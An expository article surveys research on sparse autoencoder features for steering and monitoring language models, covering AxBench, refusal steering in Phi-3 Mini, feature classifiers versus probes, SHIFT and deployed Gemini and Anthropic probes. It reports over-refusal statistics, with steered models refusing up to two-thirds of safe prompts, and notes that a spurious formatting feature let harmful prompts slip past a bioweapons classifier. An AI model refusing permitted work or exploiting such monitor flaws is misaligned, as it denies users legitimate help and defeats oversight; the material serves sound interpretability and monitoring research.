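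Two features of Gemma-2-2B show the difference between a high input score and a high output score. The first, in layer 8, activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing from the word "primary". The second, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it, the model continued "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

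Few of 6,800 randomly chosen features in two sizes of Gemma 2 scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Despite these high output scores, features in later layers can fail to respond to steering more often. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features of a 9-billion-parameter model over a range of strengths and found that 46 percent at layer 36 failed to respond at any strength, compared with 2.7 percent at layer 20.

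Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often steered text contained words from the feature's list. The average count started between 0.5 and 0.6, and rose by about 0.4 when they removed features with output scores below 0.01, which were about 60 percent of the total. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 words.

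AxBench is a more independent test because its judge is not given that list. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered features scored close to LoRA at layer 20 and higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports comes from comparing the filtered scores with AxBench's published ones. Against the researchers' own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. At layer 31, repeating the experiment without a filter had already raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, more than the filter added. Arad and colleagues suggested that this happened because they had drawn different instructions or because the language model's grading was unstable. Either way, small differences between methods on this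 benchmark deserve little weight.

The filter also changes which concepts count towards the average. Suppose that four of ten features score 0.8 and six score 0.1, for an average of 0.38. Dropping the six weak ones raises the average to 0.8 without making any concept easier to steer. The published LoRA and ReFT-r1 scores cover all the concepts, including those for which the filter leaves no feature. The filter still helps someone who wants to know which features will work, but not someone who needs one of the six missing concepts.

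*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by measuring the average score at every level of strictness, from keeping all the features to keeping very few. It used 500 AxBench concepts and one layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. A language-model agent described what activated each feature and what the feature did to the output, and a judge used these descriptions to decide which features looked steerable. This selection did 23.2 percent better than no filter and 30.5 percent better than filtering by output score. These results imply that filtering by output score did about 6 percent worse than no filter, so the output score's advantage may not carry over to other models and layers.

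### Matching features to human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, questioned AxBench's machine-written labels as well as its choice of features. They used tags written by people instead. Their data came from eleven forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users mark their posts with tags such as "baseball". Their method works as follows:

1. Run each post, with its comments, through the model and the autoencoder, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
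2. Treat each feature as a simple detector. If its share is above some threshold, it predicts that the post has a given tag.
3. Compare these predictions with the real tags for every combination of feature and tag, and keep the best threshold for each.
4. Discard tags that occur fewer than 50 times and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best-matched pairs.
5. Clamp each chosen feature at 20 different strengths, from 100 to 575, while the model answers 20 instructions. Choose the best strength on some of the answers and report the score on the others.

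The comparison in step 3 uses a version of the F1 score, a common measure of a detector's accuracy. Here TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1. The trouble with the ordinary version is that it depends on how common a tag is, so scores for common and rare tags are hard to compare. The calibrated version sets

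w = [(1 − π₀)/π₀] × [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the tag's actual frequency and π₀ is a reference frequency, the same for all tags. The researchers chose π₀ = 0.001, which makes false alarms expensive.

For example, suppose that 100 out of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Then π is 0.01 and w is about 10. We can compare a loose and a strict threshold for the same feature:

| Threshold | Correct | False alarms | Misses | F1 | Calibrated F1 |
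|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Strict | 40 | 2 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The ordinary score is better with the loose threshold, and the calibrated score is better with the strict one. According to the researchers, strictness helps because users often don't tag topics they mention only in passing. A strict threshold picks out posts that are mostly about the topic.

The method was tuned on layer 32 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, using seven of the forums, and tested on layer 17 and the other four forums. In several forums, the chosen features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result of roughly 0.6. Prompting did better overall, but feature steering came close to it on the concept grade alone, so most of feature steering's disadvantage was in fluency and following instructions.

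For example, when steered with a feature matched to "alcohol", the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. When steered with a feature for dinosaurs, it suggested the name "Dino Academy" for a video channel about applying to graduate school.

The researchers were surprised that the output score contributed little. Without it, features that matched human tags still steered well. This seems to contradict AxBench, where the best detectors steered no better than other features. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues fixed the concept and looked for the best feature, even if the match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of features and tags and kept the 50 best. Jørgensen and Hansen were therefore choosing easy concepts as well as good features. Their strict detector may also favour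 features for broad topics, which are easier to bring into an answer than a narrow grammatical pattern.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the few features with the highest detection scores was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Features pointing in nearly the same direction as a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, even if their detection scores were lower. Autoencoders often split one concept among several features, so a ranking may keep one of them and discard the rest.

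### Is the comparison with fine-tuning fair?

Jørgensen and Hansen matched a LoRA result from AxBench, but they did not train LoRA on their own tags. Those tags are mostly plain topics, while many of AxBench's concepts are awkward machine-written descriptions. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original labels, which suggests that the tags were easier for every method and that LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too.

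The comparison is also uneven because the LoRA average covers every concept on AxBench's list, while the feature average covers only tags for which the autoencoder had a good match. A fairer test would choose the tags before anyone looked at the features, train LoRA and a dense direction on the same posts, and count a tag without a matching feature as a failure.

Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen later tuned it for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen presented this as a correction to AxBench, which they mistakenly said had used one strength for all features. They used 20 instructions for tuning, while AxBench split 10 between tuning and testing, so their chosen strengths should be more reliable.

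Some of the evidence favours their method. When they steered with 100 random features under the original labels, their scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so a more generous set-up does not by itself explain their method's higher scores. The features their method selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so part of the gain comes from better selection rather than better labels.

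The judge may also have been too harsh on feature steering. With an ornithology feature active, the model wrote a biography in which Walt Disney began life as a "mousey-looking bird" and grew up among finches, but the judge gave it zero on whether it included the concept. With a feature for Spain active, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish and also got zero. However, in a small trial with students, the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

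The method failed on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen did not recommend feature steering for products, describing it as "controlled damage" to the model. They thought it was mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label matches what the feature causes. They also thought it unfair to compare steering with prompting, since developers train chat models to follow prompts.

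Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, answered with an annotated song, *Methodological disaster zone*. It raises the question of what counts as unsupervised, but offers no technical rebuttal of the new results. Potts argues that supervision enters autoencoder research when people adjust the training until they get the features they expected, or choose training text to suit a task. He estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing for training alone, and that training thousands or even millions of small supervised models would often be cheaper than training one large autoencoder. That comparison matters most to researchers who would otherwise have to train their own autoencoder. Gemma Scope's features are free, though researchers who select features as Jørgensen and Hansen did still have to pay for labels and testing.

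### Building a new direction from features

Labels and filters help to choose only among the directions an autoencoder already has. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used an autoencoder to measure the effects of steering, then built a dense vector to produce the effect they wanted.

One of their examples shows why this might help. A feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction makes the model write the digits of years, because a year usually follows. Someone who wanted the model to talk about months would need a different vector.

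To measure a vector's effect, the researchers had the model write short texts with and without it. They passed both sets of texts through the unsteered model and the autoencoder, and subtracted the average feature activities. The result shows how much more or less of each feature appears in what the steered model wrote. They repeated this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula:

effects ≈ vM + b

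Here v is the steering vector, M has one column for each feature, and b contains the changes that tend to occur whichever vector is used. To target feature j, they computed

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and scaled the result to length 1. The first term is the direction that increases feature j the most. The second is the direction that most increases the usual side effects, so subtracting it works against them.

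As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the column for "London" is (3, 4), the column for a filler feature is (2, 0), and b is 0 for London and 1.5 for filler. The direction that increases London the most, (0.6, 0.8), raises London by 5 and filler by 2.7. The term for side effects is (1, 0), and subtracting it and rescaling gives about (−0.45, 0.89). This vector raises London by 2.2 and filler by 0.6, so the effect on London is now nearly four times the effect on filler, instead of about twice.

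Each score is the product of two grades that a language model gave the steered text, one for staying on topic and one for coherence. Across nine topics, with each method at its best strength, the new vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.217 for a difference of averages and 0.129 for the feature's own direction. London had by far the largest gap, at 0.538 against 0.048 and 0.006, but the new vectors still have the highest average without it. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the difference of averages sometimes scored higher. Both models were base models continuing the words "I think", so the results may not apply to a chat model following instructions.

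Unlike Chalnev and colleagues, who relied on measured effects, He, Jin and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples at every stage in *SAE-SSV*. They converted the examples into feature activities and kept the 128 features that best separated the two classes. They then trained 50 classifiers on different samples of the data and used the classifiers' average weights to narrow the set further. Finally, they trained a steering vector that could change only the remaining features. The training rewarded moving a negative example towards the average positive one, and penalised unnatural text and changes to many features.

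They compared this with four dense-vector methods on three models. These are the percentages of outputs that showed the intended quality in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | SAE-SSV | Best dense method |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive sentiment | 63.2 | 45.6 |
| Left-leaning to right-leaning | 60.5 | 45.2 |
| Factual to false statements | 34.1 | 31.2 |

The method also came first on every task in both Gemma models, and its output usually kept more of the variety of normal text. On the third task, success means getting the model to make things up, so a high score there is little evidence that the method can make a model more truthful.

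The experiment does not show whether the autoencoder caused the improvement. The dense methods took their directions from averages, probes or principal components, but He and colleagues also trained their vector with a penalty for bad text. In AxBench, training alone made a large difference, since the trained direction scored 0.630 at layer 20 and the simple difference of averages scored 0.322. The experiment lacked a dense vector trained with the same objective and examples. Restricting the vector to a few features does let a person look at which features changed.

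A more drastic option is to rebuild the autoencoder so that it contains the concepts a user needs. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), does this for models that handle images. They began with an autoencoder of 65,536 features and scored each feature on how well it matched a known concept and on how well it steered. To measure steering, they showed a vision-language model a blank white image with one feature turned up, asked it for one word, and compared the word with the feature's label.

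About 19 percent of the features were above average on both scores. About 39 percent were above average on interpretability and 44 percent on steering, so the overlap would be 17 percent if the two were unrelated. In this autoencoder, whether a feature had a clear meaning was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would steer. The autoencoder had features for 96 percent of a standard set of 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 28 percent of 20,000 common English words.

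Kulkarni and colleagues removed the features with the lowest combined scores and trained a second, supervised set of units for concepts the user had named. This improved interpretability by 32.1 percent and steering by 14.5 percent on average. However, a person has to name the added concepts in advance, which removes some of the reason for using an autoencoder.

### The cost of turning up refusal

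The scores above mostly measure the quality of the steered text, and they can miss damage to abilities the test doesn't use. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for such damage in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to make the model refuse harmful requests more often without retraining it.

The researchers found candidate features by having the model refuse a single request, for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers tested candidates on 250 prompts and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently, making hardly any use of its label.

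The table gives percentages. The refusal figures are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised attacks. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
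| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly every unsafe prompt but also two-thirds of the safe ones. Its MMLU score fell most of the way to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals do not explain the lost accuracy. Poor reconstruction by the autoencoder does not explain it either, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back.

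Clamping the feature to 10 caused fewer needless refusals than the safety instruction did. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the model refused 36.4 percent of safe prompts with the clamp and 55.2 percent with the instruction. Against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the instruction did slightly better than the stronger clamp, with 29.4 percent of attacks succeeding compared with 32.6 percent.

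The study tested one main feature in one small model and did not compare it with steering along a dense refusal direction. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dense direction also harmed general performance, so steering a model towards refusal may harm performance whichever of these methods is used. That earlier work suggested steering only when certain conditions hold, which would leave ordinary requests unaffected but require a way to detect dangerous ones.

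### Predicting side effects before steering

Rejecting a bad feature before steering with it would take less work than running a full set of benchmarks afterwards. Duan used predicted side effects to do this, ranking new features by how consistent their effects should be and how little they should disturb other features.

The kind of improvement varied with the model. In Pythia-70M, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects, but the test did not confirm that they disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they disturbed fewer other features but were not more consistent. Gemma-2-2B showed only a partial benefit, in the amount of disturbance. When Duan replaced the Llama autoencoder with one four times as large, the side effects remained predictable, but selecting features this way helped less reliably. A user would need to recalibrate the method for each model and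 autoencoder.

Duan also steered weakly, adding one unit of each feature's direction at the last token only. One unit is small compared with the typical activation lengths that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured, which were 35 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 772 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. No one has tested whether the predictions hold at the strengths people use to change whole answers.

Testing features one at a time can also miss side effects that appear only when several are steered together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B with labels about the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Strongly suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three together, the model kept the sentence structure of these texts but replaced the ingredients and tools with placeholders,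 although nothing in the labels suggests a connection to soup or tyres.

To check whether any equally large change would have the same effect, the researchers compared suppressing the three features with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions rarely caused this failure, though they reduced the variety of words by a third. The three features seem to share a role in supplying concrete content, with each able to compensate for the loss of the others. Labels based on the passages that activate a feature would not reveal this shared role, and neither would an output score, which tests each feature on its own.

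## Classifiers built on features

A classifier uses activations that the model computes anyway to estimate, for example, whether a request is dangerous or whether a message contains someone's home address. Unlike steering, it doesn't change the activations, so it can't damage the model's output. An ordinary probe takes the raw activations as input, while a feature classifier takes the feature activities that a sparse autoencoder computes from them.

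Since late 2024, several teams have compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with probes trained on raw activations, and have come to different conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the classifiers combine the tokens of a text and in how good the raw-activation probes are.

### From feature activities to a verdict

Researchers typically build a feature classifier like this:

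1. Run each labelled text through the model, and pass the activation at every token through the autoencoder.
2. Pool each feature over the text, which means reducing its activities at all the tokens to one number. Max-pooling keeps the highest.
3. Keep the features whose pooled activity differs most, on average, between the two classes. Researchers have kept anything from 10 to 1,000.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

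If mᵢ is the pooled activity of feature i, the last step computes

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b + Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

Training fits the weights wᵢ and the offset b to the labels. A penalty on the total size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of features that a person can read.

Suppose we want to find restaurant reviews that contain a complaint. These are invented feature activities for the main words of "The waiter was rude but the soup was delicious":

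| Token | food | praise | complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiter | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| rude | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| soup | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| delicious | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| **Maximum** | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Training might give "complaint" a weight of 2, "praise" −0.5 and "food" zero, with an offset of −2. With max-pooling, s = 2 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 2.8 − 2 = 3.6, and the probability of a complaint is 0.97. The complaint feature is off at the last token, so if the classifier used only that token, s would be −3.4 and the probability 0.03.

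A standard raw probe looks only at the last token. It relies on the model having gathered the relevant information there, and it gives a weight to every number in the activation. Max-pooling, which takes the maximum of each number over the tokens, doesn't suit raw activations because their individual numbers have no special meaning. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1), and a token that strongly expresses it has the activation (3, 3), which scores 6. Two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) score only 3 each, but max-pooling them also gives (3, 3), the same as the strong token.

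An attention-pooled probe handles several tokens better. It learns two directions, q to decide which tokens matter and v to score them:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The weights aₜ add up to 1, so the score is an average over the text that leans towards the tokens q picks out.

Most comparisons report the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose three complaints score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four other reviews score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 12 pairs of a complaint and another review, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 and 0.7), so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

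A sparse autoencoder adds no information to an activation and loses some of what was there. Its features can therefore help a classifier only by making the right rule easier to learn. When training examples are few or unrepresentative, a classifier that has to choose among meaningful features may have fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the data.

### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

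In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained both kinds of classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the autoencoders on text with extra biology in it. Most of the prompts were synthetic, but people wrote one test set.

With max-pooling, the classifier trained on features did better than the one trained on raw activations on every synthetic test set. On the human prompts, classifiers that used only the last token did better than max-pooled ones, and in Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed features. Max-pooling may have done worse on these prompts because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which makes it much easier to fit quirks of the synthetic text. The team described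 the work as preliminary and raw activations as a strong baseline that may be the better choice where accuracy matters most.

They also found, oddly, that a classifier trained on the reconstruction error alone did about as well as one trained on features or on raw activations. They didn't investigate further, but suggested that the penalty on feature activity makes every feature a little too weak, which leaves some of each feature in the error. The "delicious" example from the first section shows how this could happen. Its error of (0.32, 0.16) is exactly 0.2 times the food direction plus 0.2 times the praise direction.

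The largest comparison came a few months later, when Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The project's early results, on about 60 datasets, had been more promising. Feature classifiers had beaten the baselines in 27 percent of comparisons, rising to 35 percent with fewer than 34 training examples, and had seemed notably robust to wrong labels.

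The full paper used a stricter test, which simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and measures it on fresh test data. The baselines were five ways of classifying raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers then added feature classifiers to the options and checked whether the test result improved.

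Adding feature classifiers to the practitioner's options did not improve the average test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because the method that does best on validation data sometimes does so by chance. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of one class from 5 to 95 percent, but neither change gave features an average advantage. They also compared one feature classifier directly with logistic regression while flipping up to half the labels, and the feature classifier still did no better. Newer autoencoder designs scored slightly higher than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

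These tests used only the last token, so they left out the max-pooling that had helped at Anthropic. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on 60 of the datasets:

| Feature classifier | Raw probes it had to beat | Features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

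Max-pooling made features look far more useful, but more than half of the gain disappeared when a probe on raw activations could also use the whole text. Bricken and colleagues had also pooled their raw baseline, but they pooled each activation dimension separately, which worked poorly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. The bioweapons data may also be one of the few tasks where features outperform raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they had no access to it.

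OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable view of pooled features in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an autoencoder with about half a million features to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled features generally outperformed a raw last-token probe, except on film reviews when training examples were few, probably because the last token already captured the overall sentiment and pooling added noise. For harassment, ten features were enough for competitive accuracy when training data was plentiful.

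They also tried to improve the raw probe by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and training the probe on the last activation before the model would answer. The question causes the model to gather information about the concept in one place. This "prompted probe" needed the fewest labelled examples, and with many examples it did about as well as pooled features. Combining the two helped little more, which fits the researchers' suggestion that both gather the same scattered information.

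The prompted probe takes more compute, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. Tillman and Mossing recommended it when the extra compute is acceptable, and feature classifiers when it isn't but training an autoencoder is feasible. But their raw baselines used the last token or simple pooling rather than the attention-pooled probe that had cut the advantage of features by more than half. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks.

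The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in feature selection, classifier, baseline and pooling. That seems right, though these differences don't all favor the same method. The fairest test of what the autoencoder contributes is the comparison where token selection was available to the raw probe, and features outperformed the raw probe there about one time in eleven.

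### Text unlike the training data

A monitor has to work on text its developers didn't foresee, which is where researchers most expected features to help. If a feature stands for a real concept in the model, a rule built on it should generalize better to new languages or styles than a rule built on thousands of raw activations.

The bioweapons study gave some support to this idea. Bricken and colleagues translated one of their test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set, the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90, which means they ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 4% and 10% of pairs, respectively. The raw classifier also changed its verdict on a student's question about the long-term effects of pneumonia when the question was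 in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier correctly treated both versions as harmless.

Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite on eight tasks with altered test data, where plain logistic regression on raw activations usually held up better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

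The researchers also considered whether the classifiers had picked up irrelevant features. They had a language model rank each classifier's eight features by relevance and dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen when the data changed. The larger problem was that relevant features did not generalize to the new data.

The autoencoder's training text is one likely cause. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope, whose training text was mostly English. Features from other autoencoders can work across languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. But training text can't easily explain a similar result at OpenAI. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, pooled features generalised worse than an ordinary last-token probe, even though the autoencoder was trained on a sample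 of GPT-4o's own training text. The prompted probe matched or beat the ordinary one in all four of their tests on shifted data.

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to real monitoring. They tried to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user wants help to cause harm, whether or not the model refuses. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary instructions from another. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some test prompts combined alarming text with a harmless instruction, such as finding synonyms for its words.

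A dense linear probe was almost perfect, even on the shifted test set. The best single feature sometimes came close but did not match it. Classifiers with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on the shifted ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. They suspected that their autoencoder had been trained on too little chat, so they trained it further on real model replies, which helped considerably but did not close the gap. Max-pooling made little difference here, probably because the model gathers the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message.

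The team thought harmful intent might not be a basic concept in the model, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended while the probe finds a useful mixture of many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the autoencoder may have learned it badly. They were also no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. They called the result disheartening but not decisive, though it contributed, along with other negative results, to their decision to make autoencoder research a lower priority.

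Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusion from the experiment. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether rules built on a few concepts generalise well, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts. A member of the team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it still counts against autoencoders if probes can do it and features can't. He added that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the relevant concept.

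Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflect the researchers' concept of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different one. A supervised probe will find the researchers' version, but a feature might capture the model's version and score worse on the benchmark for that reason, even if it better predicted what the model does next. The commenter suggested testing classifiers on the model's future behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse. A company that wants to block dangerous requests, however, needs a classifier that detects the researchers' version.

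### Finding faults in the training data

A practical advantage of feature classifiers is that a person can inspect the features they rely on and judge whether those features make sense. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one of the features counting most strongly towards "harmless" in the bioweapons classifier activated on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. Such instructions have little to do with whether a prompt is dangerous. The feature was active in 10 to 15 percent of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and a strong majority of that activity was on harmless prompts, so the classifier had learned a spurious correlation in the data.

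The team showed that someone could exploit this flaw to get harmful prompts past the classifier. The raw-activation classifier had the same weakness, though inspecting its weights would not have revealed it. When the team looked for weaknesses by examining the most important raw activations instead of features, they found only a much less serious one. Removing the feature and retraining made no difference on the human prompts. It lowered scores on most of the synthetic test sets, since several of them contained the same accidental pattern, so a drop in benchmark scores can accompany a real improvement.

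The DeepMind team similarly found that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned the data before comparing the methods. Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe, so their comparison probably understates what the autoencoder contributed.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two more cases, then checked whether simpler methods would have found them as well:

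- One dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that mostly activated on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. When the researchers ran the raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it also scored highest on punctuation.
- In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often "disagreed" with the labels and seemed to be right. Three language models, by majority vote, rejected 25 percent of the labels. The raw probe pointed to many of the same errors, though on the mislabelled sentences the single feature was clearly more accurate.

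Features are therefore convenient for this work but not always necessary. A raw probe produces a single ranking of texts that may mix several causes, while a feature classifier lists the causes separately. The DeepMind team added that the fault is in the data, so the autoencoder can come from a model other than the one to be monitored, such as a small open model with published features.

### Removing an unwanted concept with SHIFT

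Researchers who find a misleading pattern in their data can sometimes collect new examples that don't follow it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduces SHIFT for cases where such examples are not available. SHIFT uses a circuit to find the features that influence a classifier, and a person then decides which of those features should not influence it.

The test used short professional biographies, and the task was to tell nurses from professors. In the training data, gender matched profession perfectly, so a classifier could learn either one. The researchers trained a probe on the small model Pythia-70M, and it was only 63 percent accurate on balanced data, where gender no longer gave the answer away. SHIFT then had four steps:

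1. Estimate how much each feature, at many points in the model, affects the classifier's answer.
2. Have a person look at the influential features and mark those that have nothing to do with the task, here the ones about gender.
3. Set those features to zero while the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

The first step uses the gradient, as in the formula in the Golden Gate Claude section, but averages it over the path from the feature's actual activity down to zero.

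All four steps together raised accuracy to 93 percent, the same as for a probe trained on balanced data. They required no examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession.

Other researchers later objected that the test was too easy. Much of the information about gender in these biographies is in single words such as "she" and "Mr". They repeated the experiment and compared several ways of removing it. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate:

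| Method, trained on biased data | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off all 55 chosen features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Switch off only the 10 that read single words | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Switch off only the other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words from the text | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The ten features in the second row come from the embedding, where the model has turned each token into numbers but has not yet used its context. They account for most of the benefit to the worst group. Deleting gendered words worked even better and needed no autoencoder or circuit. That result used a probe on an earlier layer than the original experiment. On the original layer, deleting the words gave 86.5 percent.

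The critics concluded that SHIFT needs a harder test, not that it is a bad method. The test should use a concept that nobody can remove by deleting words, such as the difference between doing what a person wants and doing what merely looks good to them. Marks accepted that the result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he defended the reasoning behind the method, arguing that few others apply when data that separates the two concepts is impossible to get. A member of the DeepMind team doubted that this would happen often, because the effort that goes into interpretability could go into making the data instead.

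### Monitors in use

Large developers have mostly chosen dense probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed them in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and the 113-dataset comparison.

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training directly on long prompts cost more than ten times as much.

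MultiMax learns several directions from labelled data, scores every token along each one, and adds up the highest score from each direction. This is the same operation as max-pooling features, except that the directions come from the labels. Max-pooling needs meaningful directions, but they don't have to come from an autoencoder.

Anthropic has followed a similar path. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear probes to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. Averaging the probe's score over all the tokens worked badly on long prompts, where the dangerous part may be short. They therefore used a running average in which each new score counts for half:

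averageₜ = ½ scoreₜ + ½ averageₜ₋₁

The prompt's final score is the highest value this average reaches. If two tokens in a row score 1 and all the others score 0, the final score is 0.75 however long the prompt is, while a plain average over 1,000 tokens would be 0.002. The probe did as well as a separate classifier that uses about 2 percent as much compute as the main model, and the probe itself adds almost no compute.

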